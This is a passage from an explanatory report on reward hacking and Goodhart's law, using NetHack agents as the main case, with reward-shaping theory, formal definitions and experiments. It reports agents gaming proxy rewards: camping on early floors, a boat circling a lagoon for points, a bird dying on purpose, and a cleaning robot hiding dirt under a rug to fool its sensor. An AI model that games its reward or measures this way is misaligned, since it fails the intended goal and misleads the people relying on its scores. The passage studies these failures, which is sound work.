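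Improvements that help an agent survive on the first floor can make camping worth more than winning, even if they also help it win. Suppose each improvement also cuts the risks of the attempt tenfold. The first raises $q$ from 50% to $0.5^{0.1}$, about 93%, which makes the attempt worthwhile. The second raises it to about 99.3%, but the attempt is no longer worthwhile, because a win is still worth 24,400 and camping is now worth 200,000. The value of camping keeps growing with further improvements, while the chance of winning can't exceed 100%.

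### Camping first and winning later

An agent can camp for a while, keep the points and then try to win. NetHack doubles the whole score of a winner who stayed loyal to their original god, so points collected beforehand increase the reward for winning.

If the agent has $x$ points from camping, a win leaves it with $2(x + 12{,}200) = 2x + 24{,}400$, and a failed attempt leaves it with $x$. The attempt therefore adds $q(x + 24{,}400)$ on average. One more step of camping adds 0.2 points, and another 0.2 if the agent goes on to win, but with chance $p$ the agent dies and loses its opportunity to try. Waiting pays, to a very close approximation, as long as

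$$0.2(1 + q) > pq(x + 24{,}400).$$

The agent should therefore camp until its score reaches

$$x^* = \frac{0.2}{p}\left(1 + \frac{1}{q}\right) - 24{,}400,$$

and start at once if this number is negative. The table shows what happens to an agent that would win half its attempts.

| Chance of dying per step of camping | Points to collect before trying to win | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 50% |
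| 1 in 100,000 | 35,600 | 8.4% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 575,600 | 2.8% |

In the middle row, the agent camps for 178,000 steps. Only about 17% of its characters live that long, and half of those win. Camping raises its expected score from 12,200 to about 21,700, so it is the right choice for maximising points. In this case, even an agent certain to win once it set out would camp for 78,000 steps, and 54% of its characters would die before setting out.

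Only the doubling makes these agents leave their camp. The NLE's reward omits it, so a minimal win is worth only the 12,200 points for depth. An agent that expects 20,000 points from camping would therefore never leave, even if it were certain of winning.

Some delay on the early floors makes sense even for a player who only wants to win, since fighting weak monsters strengthens the character. But *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment*, a blog post that proposes changes to the NLE, notes that people commonly kill as few enemies as they can, because a low experience level makes dangerous monsters less likely to appear later. A player who wants points will usually choose to stay on the early floors for a different length of time than one who wants to ascend.

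### If time and points never run out

The same post makes the stronger claim that "an optimal agent that maximizes score will never beat the game", because there is no limit to the points it could collect.

In the model, this is the case where camping carries no risk. Whichever step the agent plans to win on, it could score 0.4 points more by winning one step later, so there is no best time to win. An agent that never wins collects points forever.

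NetHack calculates the final score when the game ends, so an agent that plays forever never gets one. No policy has the highest final score, because for every policy that finishes, there is another that finishes later with a higher score. This problem doesn't arise for an agent trained on the running score, as in the NLE, for which playing forever is better than any finished game.

Real games do end. Characters starve or have bad luck, and the software usually limits the number of steps. With a limit of a million steps and no risk, the best plan is to camp until there is just enough time left to win, provided that winning adds anything to the reward. The largest number a 64-bit counter can hold is a limit too, but at 0.2 points a step and 14,000 steps a second it would take about 100 million years to reach. The argument about endless play is best read as a limiting case. The table shows that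 agents with a finite life can also lose most of their wins by waiting. (The post's own proposal is a reward for exploration, which has a finite total, with a bonus for ascending.)

### Discounting a distant win

With a discount factor below 1, endless postponement stops being attractive, because a win now counts for more than the same win later. But a distant win may then count for almost nothing. If winning takes 100,000 steps and the discount factor is 0.999, the reward for it shrinks by a factor of

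$$0.999^{100{,}000} \approx e^{-100} \approx 4 \times 10^{-44}.$$

The 24,400 points for winning are now worth about $10^{-39}$ of a point at the start of the game. Camping, with the original 1 in 10,000 chance of death, is worth

$$\frac{0.2}{1 - 0.999 \times 0.9999} \approx 182.$$

The agent therefore camps even if it could win with certainty. A guaranteed win would be worth more than camping only with a discount factor above about 0.99997, but the learning algorithm that Matthews and colleagues tested on NetHack collapsed above 0.9995.

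This comparison undervalues going deeper, since an agent also earns points on the way down. Suppose the agent can reach the next floor immediately and gets 50 points for doing so, but the character dies ten times as often there. If monsters on that floor also yield 0.2 points a step, the agent can expect about 100 more points there, or 150 with the bonus, so it stays put. If they yield 0.4, the total is about 250 and it goes down. Depending on these numbers, an agent may go down several floors and settle where more danger no longer brings enough extra points, which could easily be forty floors above the Amulet.

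If the reward includes the doubling, an agent already at the altar with 12,200 points will win the game, because the offering brings another 12,200 immediately, while continuing to kill jackals is worth a discounted 182. With the NLE's reward, the offering brings almost nothing, so killing jackals is still worth more. Discounting can therefore make an agent finish a game it has nearly won, but only if winning itself earns a reward.

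### Can points guide an agent without changing its goal?

Researchers often add small rewards to help an agent find a distant one. This practice, called reward shaping, can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. In a 1998 experiment, an agent learning to ride a bicycle got extra reward for progress towards its destination, and it learned to ride in a loop to collect that reward repeatedly.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids such loops. The designer gives every state $s$ of the game a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the extra reward

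$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses about as much when it moves back. Adding $F$ leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses. According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), no other additive change to the reward preserves the best policy across all possible environments, and this holds even when the designer has some kinds of knowledge about how the environment behaves.

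The NLE's reward, $S_{t+1} - S_t$, looks like an example because, without discounting, it is the formula above with the game score as the potential. If researchers gave a reward of 1 for ascending and added the changes in score, they might hope that the points would guide the agent while winning remained the best policy.

The hope fails at the end of the game. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the shaping rewards over a game of $N$ steps. Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

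$$\gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The agent can't influence the starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$, but its actions can affect which state the game ends in. In Grześ's example, an agent chooses between two final states. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has no reward and a potential of 1,000. The agent should choose the first state without shaping, but shaping makes the second the better choice whenever the discount factor is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

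In NetHack, a camper that dies with 2,000 points would collect a total reward of 2,000, and a winner with the lowest possible score would collect 12,201. The reward of 1 for winning is too small to matter, and a camper that lives long enough collects more than that winner. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the winning policy earns the most reward.

Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state the game ends. The agent then loses reward equal to its entire score on the last step. The camper gets $2{,}000 - 2{,}000 = 0$, and the winner gets $12{,}200 - 12{,}200 + 1 = 1$. The agent can still use points during the game to learn which situations are promising, but they add nothing to its total reward. The deduction must also apply when the software stops a game at its step limit, or the agent could keep its points by surviving until then.

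Discounting creates a second mismatch. The theorem requires a reward of $\gamma S_{t+1} - S_t$, but the NLE's reward is $S_{t+1} - S_t$, which is larger by $(1-\gamma)S_{t+1}$. For a character with 2,000 points and a discount factor of 0.999, the difference is 2 points a step, ten times what the camper gets from jackals.

### How the link between score and progress breaks

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the failures covered by Goodhart's law into four kinds, which Garrabrant introduced in an earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

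Regressional failures come from noise. If a score depends partly on skill and partly on luck, choosing the agent with the highest score also selects for good luck. Suppose skill and luck contribute equally to the differences in score between NetHack agents, and both follow a normal distribution. If an agent scores 1,000 points above average, about 500 of those points come from skill. This happens with any imperfect measure, but it is the mildest kind of failure, since the agent with the highest score is still the most likely to be the most skilled.

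In an extremal failure, a relationship that holds for ordinary values no longer holds at very high ones. Among ordinary NetHack players, a higher score usually means a better game. A score at the limit of the counter probably means that the player found a repeatable trick, such as the bug that creates gold from statues, and comparing such scores reveals little about skill.

Camping is mainly a causal failure. Players who get further tend to have more points because they have fought more on the way, but gaining points some other way doesn't move them forward. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests testing for this kind of failure by checking whether it disappears when one only chooses among existing cases, without trying to change them. Picking high-scoring games from an archive of human play would mostly turn up strong games, but training an agent to raise its score might produce one that keeps killing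 jackals instead of advancing.

Adversarial failures involve someone else with a different goal. A competition entrant who only wants a prize has a reason to build a bot that farms points, even if it could never ascend. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a possibly untrue story in which British authorities in India paid a reward for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras. NetHack players did something very similar when they bred black puddings to kill them.

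The kinds overlap, since an agent that camps for a million turns has both broken the causal link and reached scores far outside the normal range. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial kind is too broad to be useful and that the regressional kind doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The division still helps in choosing a remedy. For example, testing an agent on more games reduces the effect of luck but doesn't prevent camping.

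How much harm a proxy does also depends on how large its errors can get. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on how common extreme gaps between goal and measure are, and that frequent large gaps make harm more likely. Large gaps are possible in NetHack because points for depth stop at 12,600, while points for kills and gold have no limit. Camping also takes time away from descending, so the error isn't independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a version of the theory that doesn't assume independence.

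### Which proxies can never mislead?

A stricter approach asks whether a proxy could mislead even once. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) compare a proxy with the true reward, meaning a reward that captures the intended goal exactly. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the true reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect and $J_2(\pi)$ for the proxy reward it can expect. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

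$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A player that maximises the score can fail to win if the score reward and the win reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders. In the camping model, the safer camper averages 20,000 points but never wins, while an agent that sets out at once with a 50% chance of winning averages 12,200 points.

A proxy reward can be incomplete without being hackable. Suppose the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen are equally valuable to clean, but a household robot gets a reward only for the attic and the bedroom. This proxy is unhackable because the robot never gets more reward for cleaning a less valuable set of rooms. If the robot gets a reward only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning both is more valuable.

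The robot in this example either cleans each room or doesn't, so it has only eight policies. Most learning agents choose actions with probabilities that they can adjust by any small amount. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the available policies include some policy and every small enough adjustment to it, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the available policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

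A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward defines a direction in the space of these frequencies. If the directions for score and winning differ, and the agent can change these frequencies slightly in any direction, some small change raises the expected score and lowers the expected reward for winning. The same is true among policies with nearly the highest possible expected score, because they too can vary in every direction.

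By contrast, for any finite list of policies that differ in more than one way, some useful proxy never misranks them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition about how the policies differ, correcting the original theorem. So a score might rank ten finished NetHack agents correctly even though it would be a hackable training reward. But the theorem shows only that such a proxy exists, and the in-game score may not be one.

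The main result doesn't imply that training will find a bad policy, or that the damage will be large. It also covers harmless cases, such as a strange policy that wins often with a very low score, which an agent trained on points would be unlikely to discover. It applies to nearly every reward one might use in place of ascension, including depth, gold and exploration, so it can't show that the score is a worse choice than those.

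### A proxy that works for ordinary play

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider this definition too strict and base their own on how people choose proxies. A designer usually has some normal behaviour in mind, such as the way people drive, and picks a measure that correlates with the goal under that behaviour. They call this behaviour the base policy. A reward is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it gets less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the same definition.

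In one simulation, a program controls some of the cars on a highway, and the goal is to cut travel times. Average speed is a good proxy for this goal when cars drive as people do. The program maximised average speed by blocking the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic flowing while other cars waited. The true reward fell from about −2,280 for the base policy to −57,380. In all five test settings, training on the proxy alone gave worse results than the base policy.

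This definition uses the step-by-step correlation between two rewards. In NetHack, the step on which a character ascends adds nothing to the NLE's running score, so if ascension is the true reward, no step gives both rewards and their correlation is slightly negative. By this definition, the running score isn't a proxy for ascension, although people who ascend usually have high scores. The correlation would be positive if the running score included the doubling.

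Whether an agent is reward hacking also depends on the base policy. Suppose the base policy is that of players who set out at once and win half their games, and the agent's reward is the doubled score. The safer agent in the table maximises that score but wins only 8.4% of its games, so it is reward hacking. If the base policy is instead an agent that never wins, no agent can win less often, so no amount of camping counts as reward hacking. Applying the definition to the agents of 2020 would require a different true reward, such as depth.

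The definition also leads to a guarantee. Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and let $\chi^2$ measure how far a new policy's situations and actions differ from those of the base policy. Suppose the new policy raises the average proxy reward by $P$ and the average true reward by $G$, each counted in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

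$$G \ge \frac{P - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}}{r}.$$

With a correlation of 0.8 and $\chi^2 = 1$, the square root is 0.6, so the theorem guarantees a real improvement once the proxy has risen by more than 0.6 standard deviations. The further the agent strays from the base policy, the more the proxy must rise before the guarantee holds. When Laidlaw and colleagues subtracted a penalty for straying, the traffic program reached −1,150, better than the base policy.

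### What happens as agents get better at the proxy

Theory does not establish how often this happens when agents learn. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulations: traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and measured both the proxy and the true reward.

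The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of them, it fell suddenly once the network reached a certain size, because the agent switched to a different strategy. In a traffic simulation that used speed as the proxy, smaller networks let a car merge onto the highway, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp. A researcher who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning. In most cases, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated both early in training and at the end, so a positive correlation did not guarantee safety.

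In one of the harmless cases, Pan and colleagues treated Riverraid's score as the true reward but trained the agent on a different one, for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and lived longer, and they also scored more because the game gives points for passing checkpoints. Some agents did find a bug that kept the plane from moving at the start, where it was safe. In a different Riverraid test, with smooth flying as part of the goal, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

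In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how common this rise and fall is in many small artificial environments, including random ones with up to 512 states. For each environment, they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, and mixed the two in different proportions to make proxies that ranged from close to the true reward to far from it. They then computed policies that maximised each proxy more and more strictly. In 19.3% of the 30,400 results, the true reward peaked and then fell.

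Their explanation uses the same space of frequencies as Skalse and colleagues' theorem. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces. If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from that of the true reward, an agent that starts inside the solid at first increases both rewards. When it reaches a face, it can only continue along the surface, which may lower the true reward. A loose NetHack analogy is an agent that first learns to fight better, which helps it both score points and win. Once it can't fight any better, it can gain more points only by changing how it spends its time.

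The 19.3% figure shows that a flawed proxy often causes no drop, but it isn't an estimate for games, since designers don't draw scoring rules at random. Karwowski and colleagues also devised a rule for stopping early that avoided every drop, given a limit on how far the proxy's direction could be from the true one. However, the rule lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

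A more recent experiment, in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026), gives a robot four patches of dirt to carry to a bin and a sensor that counts squares that don't look dirty. The robot can also throw a rug over the dirt. When trained on the sensor, it reached a reading of 23 but delivered no dirt. A second robot, trained with examples of honest cleaning and a penalty for hiding or abandoning dirt, delivered two patches and had the same reading, so the two robots would be rated equal on the sensor alone.

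### Where NetHack departs from these assumptions

The camping model treats danger and income as constant. In NetHack, staying on the first floor gets harder over time, because a camper needs food and stronger monsters appear as the character gains experience. The character also keeps its points for depth after a failed attempt. Both differences make camping less attractive than it is in the model.

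More importantly, the model assumes that the agent knows what winning is worth and how likely it is. An agent that has never come near the altar cannot have learned either. It may camp because points on the early floors are the only reward it has found, and in that case it would camp even if winning were worth a billion points. A weak agent's camping is therefore poor evidence for the argument about unlimited scores, which concerns an agent that has already found the best policy.

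Skalse and colleagues' theorem assumes a finite environment in which the policy can depend on the full state of the game, but a NetHack player sees only part of the dungeon. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* points out that many agents see even less than a person would, since they can't read an open menu or the list of items they are carrying. Many situations look identical to such an agent, so it can't adjust its behaviour separately in each one. Its policies may then not vary continuously in every direction, as the theorem requires. For smaller sets of policies, raising the score can lower the chance of winning in some cases but not in others.

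Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee applies only if the new policy never reaches a situation that the base policy would never reach. To measure how far the two policies differ, researchers also have to compare how often each situation comes up. Both are harder in a roguelike such as NetHack, because it generates its levels at random and two games almost never contain exactly the same situation. Researchers would have to compare coarser descriptions, such as floor, health and experience level, and the guarantee would then hold only if those descriptions captured everything that matters for the reward.

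## What did NetHack agents do when points decided their reward or rank?

In 2021, several hundred entrants competed to build the best NetHack agent. No agent won the game, so points decided the ranking. Some agents stayed on the first floor, and some quit once they had enough points. Two years later, an agent trained only on points instead hurried down the stairs and died early. Later accounts mostly mention the agents that stayed on early floors. Some say the agents learned to do this, but in the clearest case people had programmed it.

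### The NetHack Challenge

Hambro and colleagues organised the NetHack Challenge for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The challenge ran for 144 days and drew 631 submissions from 483 entrants. Entrants could write a program by hand, train a neural network or combine the two. Every agent played the full game through the NLE, and the software rotated the starting character, so a team couldn't enter an agent that could play only a valkyrie.

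In the development phase, each submission played 512 games. The top 15 entries in each track qualified for the final phase, where teams could submit three times and each submission played up to 4,096 games.

The organisers ranked agents by number of ascensions (wins), then by median score, then by mean score. The first criterion was the intended goal, and it strongly favoured agents with even a small chance of winning. An agent that wins one game in a thousand has about a 98% chance of winning at least once in 4,096 games, and a single win would have put it ahead of every agent without one. But no agent won, so they all tied at zero and the median score decided the order. Like a reward for winning, the number of wins didn't distinguish a bad agent from a slightly better one.

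The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of about 5,300 points, less than half of the 12,200 points that the lowest-scoring win possible would earn. It is a hand-written program that switches from exploring to fighting when a monster appears, and from fighting to healing in an emergency. In a fight, it rates 34 possible actions, such as hitting or shooting in each of eight directions, and takes the highest-rated one. It can also solve Sokoban, a set of boulder puzzles in a side branch of the dungeon, and work out what an item is from its shop price.

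Hand-written programs took the top three places overall. AutoAscend's median score was nearly three times that of RAPH, the best entry with a neural network, and RAPH also relied heavily on hand-written rules. Hambro and colleagues think that programmers had an advantage because they could directly code long-term plans, such as finding the underground town of Minetown. An agent that learns by trial and error has to discover that such a plan is worthwhile. The neural entries still improved on the 2020 baseline, with a median score nearly five times as high.

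### Why the median favoured caution

The median is the middle score when games are ranked, so it depends on how many games score above a given level, but not on how far above it they score. If an agent's median is 5,000, raising a valkyrie game from 30,000 points to 300,000 leaves the median unchanged, while raising a tourist game from 1,000 to 6,000 moves that game into the upper half and can raise the median.

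Teams therefore gained most by improving their weakest characters. Some did this in ways that also made their agents better at NetHack. Kakao Brain, whose agent learned entirely by reinforcement learning, trained separate agents for healers, rangers, rogues, tourists and wizards, and used one general agent for the other roles. AutoAscend's makers found that better rules for eating helped a lot, especially with characters poorly suited to fighting.

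But a median also favours safe play over a gamble with a higher average. Suppose a weak character scores 3,000 points in almost every game if it stays on the first floor. If it goes deeper, it scores 40,000 in one game out of five and 800 in the rest, for an average of 8,640 and a median of 800. Staying on the first floor gives a median of 3,000, so it ranks higher in the Challenge, even though going deeper earns nearly three times as many points on average and explores more of the dungeon.

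Agents that stay rather than descend also miss few points directly, because reaching dungeon level 10 earns only 450 points for depth. A character that gets there still needs nearly 5,000 more points from other sources, mainly kills, to match AutoAscend's median score.

The median also gave teams a reason to end good games early. Once a game's score is safely above the agent's usual median, more points don't raise the median, but playing on takes time the agent could use for its other games. Submissions had two hours for 512 games in the development phase, or one every 14 seconds on average, and a day for 4,096 games in the final phase, or one every 21 seconds.

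### Quitting, staying upstairs and starving

Hambro and colleagues recorded how each finalist's games ended. The table gives the share that ended by quitting and the two most common other endings.

| Entry | Quit | Other common endings |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAscend (1st hand-written) | 34% | Starvation 5%, giant bat 3% |
| 2nd hand-written | 44% | Starvation 5%, rothe (a horned beast) 2% |
| 3rd hand-written | 16% | Starvation 7%, rothe 5% |
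| RAPH (1st neural) | 46% | Jackal 4%, starvation 4% |
| 2nd neural | 11% | Jackal 5%, giant bat 4% |
| 3rd neural | Not among the top four endings | Jackal 7%, starvation 6% |
| 4th neural | Not among the top four endings | Dwarf 10%, gnome lord 8% |

Hambro and colleagues think the scores of two entries, RAPH and the second hand-written program, look like those of agents that ended games early. These two entries also have the most recorded quits. The quitting figures alone don't prove that the agents ended games early, because they don't give the reason for quitting and may include games that the software stopped when time ran out.

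RAPH and the third neural entry also appear to have stayed on the first floor, leaving it only by accident, such as by falling through a hole. Their deaths to jackals fit this, since jackals are among the first monsters a player meets. The fourth neural entry died mostly to dwarves and gnomes, which live mainly in the Gnomish Mines, a side branch that begins a few floors down. It probably went deeper than RAPH in many games, but it finished three places lower in the neural track.

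Starvation was common among the finalists. The organisers suggest that staying near the top of the dungeon contributed to it, because agents that don't explore find less food. A character weakened by hunger can also faint and be killed by something that would otherwise be harmless. In 32% of AutoAscend's games, the character had fainted from hunger when the game ended, although starvation was the listed cause of death in only 5%.

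Hunger isn't a reliable sign of camping, however. AutoAscend was programmed to eat fresh corpses and carried food first, and to pray for help only once its character was fainting. This is partly why its characters fainted at some point in 93% of games. The record of which levels the agents visited is much better evidence of camping.

The organisers concluded that many teams "optimised in-game score at the expense of progressing into the dungeon", and recommended that future competitions use a measure that better reflects progress.

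### An agent that learned to rush

During the Challenge, a team called Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5 published a learning algorithm for others to build on. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) later used it to train NetHack agents on three rewards: the game score, a reward based on a language model's judgements of events in the game, and a mixture of the two.

The agent trained only on score went down the stairs quickly, before its character was strong enough for the monsters below, collecting points for each new level and for the gold it found there. The agent with the language model's reward killed more monsters, gained more experience levels and lived longer. It also finished with a higher game score, although it had received no reward for points.

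Rushing was therefore not even a good way to get points. The agent had found a strategy that earned points early in training and failed to find a better one. An inexperienced agent that happens upon the stairs gets 50 points immediately. The reward includes no penalty for dying later. The agent only misses the points it could have earned by surviving, and an agent that has never survived for long has no experience of those points.

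Score-trained agents had gone downstairs before, as Küttler and colleagues' monk did in 2020.

### Did agents learn to camp?

Hambro and colleagues describe strategies that teams used in the Challenge, and they call the restriction of agents to the top levels intentional. Dharna and colleagues, in a collection of surprising things that AI systems have done, write instead that many high-scoring agents "learned to 'camp'" on early levels and kill monsters repeatedly.

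RAPH's neural network took control only when a monster was nearby. It could then move, attack, wait, pray or write "Elbereth", a word that keeps weaker monsters away. Hand-written rules handled exploration and chose which skill to use at any moment. The network had no action for taking the stairs, so it couldn't have learned to stay on the first floor to get points. RAPH stayed there because its makers wrote rules that kept it there. The published description of the third neural entry is consistent with either explanation, learned behavior or hand-written rules.

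The Challenge is therefore weaker evidence about learning than the later account suggests. It is better evidence of how people respond to a ranking. The teams knew that the aim of NetHack is to ascend, but some still built agents that stayed near the entrance because that was how to place well. A different training reward for RAPH's network wouldn't have sent the agent downstairs, but a different ranking rule might have led its makers to send it there.

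Some separate evidence suggests that agents can learn to camp. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* reports that many agents trained to maximise score stay on the easy levels, while an agent rewarded for exploration got significantly further and didn't linger at the start. The paper describes this behaviour only in general terms and doesn't count how often agents camped.

### How the same points can favour camping or rushing

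The same score can favour either camping or rushing, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the camper from the earlier model is a good fighter that earns 0.2 points and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying at each step. If it rushes instead, it tries to reach a new floor every 100 steps and has a 75% chance of surviving each attempt. Each new floor earns it 100 points, half for depth and half from gold.

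A poor fighter earns 0.05 points a step by camping, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying on each step and survives only half its attempts to go down. The table shows the average number of points each plan earns. The last row discounts later points.

| Agent and conditions | Camping | Rushing |
|---|---|---|
| Poor fighter, unlimited time, no discounting | 50 | 100 |
| Good fighter, unlimited time, no discounting | 2,000 | 300 |
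| Good fighter, game stops after 1,000 steps | 190 | 280 |
| Good fighter, discount factor of 0.999 | 180 | 210 |

The poor fighter should rush because it will die soon and has few future points to lose. As it learns to fight, staying alive becomes more valuable, and camping overtakes rushing. A time limit makes rushing better again, because the camper loses most of its points while the rusher has already collected its own. Discounting has a similar effect. The good fighter rushes with a discount factor of 0.999, but with 0.9999 it would camp, which would be worth about 1,000 points against 290 for rushing.

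These numbers are invented, so we can't use them to identify the cause in any particular experiment. A time limit probably doesn't explain the rushing in Klissarov and colleagues' experiment, since the agent that lived longer collected more points in the same task. Poor fighting skill or discounting could explain it.

Whether a risk is worth taking also depends on how scores are combined across games. Reinforcement learning normally aims for a high average, so one lucky descent worth thousands of points can make up for many early deaths. The Challenge's ranking used the median, so rare successes earned no credit. A team could train a network on points, find that it took too many risks to rank well, and add a rule to keep it on the upper dungeon levels.

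### Did a higher score still mean better play?

None of the Challenge agents had to choose between more points and a win. Even among AutoAscend's valkyries, only about one in twenty reached dungeon level 10, which is at least 35 levels above the Sanctum. The campers gave up depth but had no realistic chance of ascending anyway, so their behaviour doesn't test the argument that a perfect score-maximiser would never win.

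It is also unclear how much further the agents would have got under another ranking rule, because nobody ran the same competition with one. If the organisers had ranked agents by depth, teams might have built programs that rushed to the stairs with a first-level character, much as the score-trained agent did in 2023.

There is good evidence that the score still tracked better play at this early stage. Characters that people find easy, such as valkyries and samurai, scored higher than tourists and healers. AutoAscend got its high median score with skills that any winning player needs, including fighting, healing and finding food. In Klissarov and colleagues' experiment, the agent that fought better and lived longer also outscored the one that rushed. The score's frequent rewards also helped agents learn. Agents rewarded only for reaching the third level never got there, whereas the score-trained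 agent readily went down.

In a more recent study by Singh and colleagues, language models could see their scores and revise their notes between rounds. In an early game, Claude Opus 5.5 dug down to dungeon level 11 with a character still at experience level 1 and died with 576 points, 500 of them for depth. It settled on a different plan, which was to dig if it found a digging tool and otherwise to kill monsters first to gain experience. In the tenth round of revisions, its average score jumped to about 9,000, mostly because of three games in which it had built up its character first. One game that round reached 25,822 points. Here the score was a better measure of progress than depth would have been, since a weak character on dungeon level 11 is close to death.

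The main evidence on the other side comes from the neural track of the Challenge, where RAPH came first while staying on the first floor and an agent that seems to have gone further came fourth. RAPH may well have been the better fighter, but its rank was a poor measure of how well it could explore.

Küttler and colleagues had defended the score as a sensible measure of early progress, and the Challenge only partly supports them. Among agents that were all trying to advance, more points probably did mean better play. But even before agents were good enough to win, teams were gaining points by not advancing. The best agent's median score at the time was just above what Hambro and colleagues consider a beginner's.

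### How far agents have got by late 2026

Scores alone can't show how much NetHack agents have improved since the Challenge. Claude Opus 5.5's mean score of about 5,800 points over its last five rounds isn't directly comparable to AutoAscend's median of 5,300. Claude also played only valkyries, with an expert guide to the game and at most 50,000 actions, whereas AutoAscend had to play every role.

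BALROG, a benchmark that tests language models on games, gives a better view of recent progress. It runs NetHack through the NLE and uses a character's depth and experience to estimate how likely a human player would be to win from that point. An actual win counts as 100%. In the early results on BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* page, OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest average, 1.57%. The best single run, by a different model, reached level 3.

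GPT-6 Astra has since reached 20.61% in the best of its five games on BALROG's leaderboard. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did better by giving coding agents a complete log of their play, which the agents could search with their own programs. The best first attempt, with GPT-5.6, reached 25.66%. When an agent could play the same dungeon five times and keep its log, the best result was 40.8%. Replaying a dungeon is easier than ordinary NetHack, because what an agent learns about the map remains true after it dies.

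These percentages are best results rather than typical ones, and they don't mean that an agent would win a fifth or two-fifths of its games. A language model may reach a given depth in a much worse position than a person would, or be less able to continue from there.

GPT-6 Astra's 20.61% also seems low for a model that won in September 2026, but the result depends on the set-up as well as the model. BALROG's standard agent sees only the last 16 observations and has no tools. Fox and colleagues also stopped each game after 20,000 actions, which may be too few for even a good player to win.

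No agent won a game in the Challenge, on BALROG's leaderboard or in Fox and colleagues' tests, and Singh and colleagues report no win in 2,460 games. All four used the NLE. GPT-6 Astra won a game and Ryan and colleagues' search system found winning paths, but both results came outside these benchmarks.

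## Has the same happened in other games, and does knowing the aim help?

Agents in a boat race, two arcade games and battles between small armies have also collected points instead of advancing. The games' designers set the points in the race and the arcade games, while researchers wrote the reward for the battles. None of these agents knew the aim of a race or a battle, but language models do, and there is some evidence on how much difference this makes.

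### Circling a lagoon in CoastRunners

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course.

OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets repeatedly, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored about 20% more than human players on average, and more than a boat can score by completing the course normally.

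To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the course has 60 targets worth 10 points each, and a ten-second circuit of the lagoon earns 30 points. Completing the course earns at most 600 points, while 21 circuits earn 630 in three and a half minutes. A bonus for finishing would change the agent's best plan only if it were worth more than the points the agent could still earn in the lagoon before time ran out.

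Later retellings differ from OpenAI's account. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, but OpenAI was using the game's ordinary score. Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game, but OpenAI ran it through Universe, its own software for training agents, and its post shows a web game. The first difference matters more because researchers can remove a shaping reward and still train on the original reward, whereas this agent had no other reward.

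OpenAI doesn't report fixing the agent. It suggests letting agents learn from human demonstrations, since nearly everyone would try to finish the race, or having people judge the agent's play and perhaps share control with it. It also suggests training on many similar games, so that the agent picks up a "common sense" idea of what such games reward. OpenAI warns that this could fail too, because an agent used to small penalties for driving off the road might treat it as a minor mistake where it is dangerous.

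### Dying on purpose in Road Runner

In the Atari game Road Runner, the player controls a bird chased by a coyote, and earns points by eating birdseed and knocking out the coyote. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an exploit that earlier researchers had found. If the bird dies at just the right moment, the agent repeats part of level 1. It earns more points there than on level 2, which takes a long time to master.

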